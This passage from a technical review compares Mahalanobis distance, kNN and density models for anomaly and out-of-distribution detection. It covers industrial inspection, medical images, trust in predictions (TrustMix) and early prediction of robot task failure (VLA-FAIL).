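All of these results come from benchmarks or competitions. Ferrari, Osmani and Lamma (2026), in *Mahalanobis PatchCore*, come closer to practice by testing on confidential images from commercial inspection of ampoules and vials. Their method combines the two main simple scores. It reduces the number of features, estimates the mean $\mu$ and the covariance $\Sigma=LL^\top$ of normal patches, and transforms each reduced vector $v$ to

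$$z=L^{-1}(v-\mu).$$

Ordinary distance between transformed vectors then equals Mahalanobis distance between the reduced ones, so PatchCore's search can proceed as before.

On the three industrial datasets, the average AUROC rose from 0.981 to 0.986. On MVTec AD, the method lost a little accuracy but cut peak memory from 5.41 to 2.78 gigabytes, mainly by processing training images in batches. The memory saving may matter more to a manufacturer than the small gain in AUROC. These results are good evidence that a simple score can work on real production images, but they come from existing datasets and do not include counts of defects or false alarms from a running line.

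High scores on one product are also weak evidence of how a detector will perform in a warehouse with thousands of products. In *Kaputt* (2025), a large dataset of damaged items, none of the anomaly detectors tested had an AUROC above 0.570. Items and their poses vary widely, and the detector has few undamaged examples of each item, too few for either a normalizing flow or a nearest-neighbour search to describe normal variation.

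### Medical images

On *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a benchmark of medical images, the best-performing scores are computed from features rather than from a classifier's outputs. But showing that simple scores are enough would require comparing them with flows or diffusion models on the same features.

Di Salvo and colleagues come closest to such a comparison. In their work on chest X-rays and skin lesions, a small autoencoder maintained its performance on larger extractors, while Mahalanobis++ declined. The autoencoder is a trained addition to the detector, though not a density model.

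The kind of shift matters at least as much as the choice of score. kNN on frozen DINOv2 features almost never confused a chest X-ray with colon tissue, but it did poorly on new classes from the same domain. In a hospital, a simple score on a general-purpose extractor takes little compute and could catch scans sent to the wrong program. Using it to detect diseases missing from the training data would be much riskier, because the program may give a confident but wrong diagnosis when the score misses one.

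### Text and unreliable predictions

In benchmarks, a single Gaussian fitted to the features of a large language model can detect text from another source, as in the Qwen3 experiments. Subtler shifts are harder to detect. In Balachandran's experiment, Mahalanobis distance and kNN both did little better than chance at detecting a held-out newsgroup topic.

A person using a model's prediction usually cares whether it is right, not whether the input is unusual. Ziomek, Osborne and Teh (2026), in *TrustMix*, use Mahalanobis distance to decide how far to trust a model. In its basic form, their method mixes the model's predicted distribution $p_f$ with a cautious fallback $p_0$:

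$$p(y\mid x)=T(x)\,p_f(y\mid x)+\big(1-T(x)\big)\,p_0(y\mid x).$$

A small network computes the trust $T$, which lies between 0 and 1, from the distance. Its weights are constrained so that trust cannot rise as the distance grows. For classification, the method mixes logits instead of probabilities.

Suppose a model predicts 10 with variance 1, and the fallback has mean 4 and variance 9. If the trust in the model is 0.8, the combined mean is 8.8. The variance is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 9 + 0.8 × 0.2 × 6² = 8.36, so the standard deviation rises from 1 to about 2.9. The last term in the variance comes from the difference between the two means.

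Fitting the trust network requires only ID data that the model has not trained on. If the model makes larger errors on the inputs that lie farther from its training data, lowering trust with distance improves the likelihood of the correct answers. Ziomek and colleagues tested the method on tabular, image and language tasks and found that predictions got worse as distance increased. This supports using Mahalanobis distance to flag unreliable predictions, although they did not compare it with a richer density model.

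The tests cover classification and regression, not free-form answers from a chatbot. The connection between distance and error could be weaker for such answers, since a language model may invent a reference in reply to an ordinary question. The prompt is then close to the training data, so its distance doesn't help detect the error. A detector would also need information from the answer.

### Predicting when a robot will fail

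*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) directly compares Mahalanobis distance with a richer density model on physical robots. The robots run vision-language-action models, which output a short sequence of actions based on camera images, the robot's position and a written instruction. The robot carries out the first few actions, then the model plans again. The goal is to predict task failure early enough for a person to step in, without collecting examples of failure.

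Their first detector is a Mahalanobis distance on the features just before the output layer. These models turn random noise into actions, so the features vary even when the scene does not. Seligmann and colleagues remove that variation by always using the same noise vector for the detector. For each position $s$ in the action sequence, they compute the mean $\mu_s$ and covariance $\Sigma_s$ of the features $f_s$ over the training data. The score of an observation $o$ is the largest distance at any position:

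$$S(o)=\max_s\,(f_s(o)-\mu_s)^\top(\Sigma_s+\lambda I)^{-1}(f_s(o)-\mu_s).$$

The second detector measures how much the robot's new plan differs from the unused part of its previous one. It divides this difference by the robot's speed, because a one-centimetre difference matters more in slow, precise work, and averages the result over time. VLA-FAIL raises an alarm when either score passes its threshold.

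The researchers tested two models, X-VLA and the larger π0.5, on six tasks, with about 80 attempts each. The three baselines each draw 32 samples. ACE measures how varied the sampled actions are, STAC compares successive distributions of plans, and Diff measures how well the model can reconstruct its own plan from noisy versions. They also replaced the Mahalanobis distance with two detectors trained on the same features: a flow-matching density model and random network distillation, which trains a network to imitate a random one and treats large errors as a sign of unfamiliar input.

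The measure is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high if a detector catches most failures with few false alarms. Averaged over the six tasks, the results were:

| Detector | X-VLA | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.91 | 0.72 |
| Flow-matching density | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| Random network distillation | 0.92 | 0.73 |
| Consistency of plans | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| VLA-FAIL (Mahalanobis and consistency) | 0.94 | 0.77 |
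| ACE | 0.91 | 0.67 |
| Diff | 0.93 | 0.71 |
| STAC | 0.48 | 0.78 |

Mahalanobis distance and the flow-matching density score similarly on average but differ on individual tasks. With X-VLA, the density model scores 0.95 on a cup task, where Mahalanobis distance scores 0.78, but 0.78 on a stacking task, where Mahalanobis distance scores 0.97. Some of these differences may be chance, because most of the density model's results come from a single run. The density model also raises the preparation time from 70 to 183 minutes. Seligmann and colleagues cite earlier work in which a flow-matching density performed best, but that work used embeddings of the robot's observations instead of last-layer features.

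The choice of features mattered more than the choice of score. With π0.5, switching from fixed-noise features back to features computed from random noise lowered the result for random network distillation from 0.73 to 0.49. On the fixed-noise features, all three feature-based scores were within 0.04 of one another.

Plan consistency alone performs better on average than the combined detector on both models, which weakens the argument for adding a feature distance. However, the feature distance, a Mahalanobis score, tends to react earlier and detects when the robot steadily repeats the same useless action. Neither signal helps if the robot confidently ignores its instruction.

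Setting a threshold was difficult. When calibrated on 20 successful attempts, the Mahalanobis detector caught all of X-VLA's failures in the kitchen task but only 7% in the block task, and it caught 1% of π0.5's failures in the kitchen task. One unusual success among the 20 can raise the threshold so high that almost nothing triggers it. VLA-FAIL adds one to three milliseconds to each planning step, which is fast enough for real use, but these were laboratory trials, and Seligmann and colleagues warn against relying on it alone for safety around people.

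In driving, an object detector can miss an unknown object before any feature score is computed. Montoya and colleagues took object detectors trained on road scenes and tested them on images of very different objects. Feature-based scores identified about 9% of the unknown objects, compared with about 3% for output-based scores. Most of the others never received a score because the detector had not marked them as objects. A better density model would not find them, since it would have no feature vectors to score.
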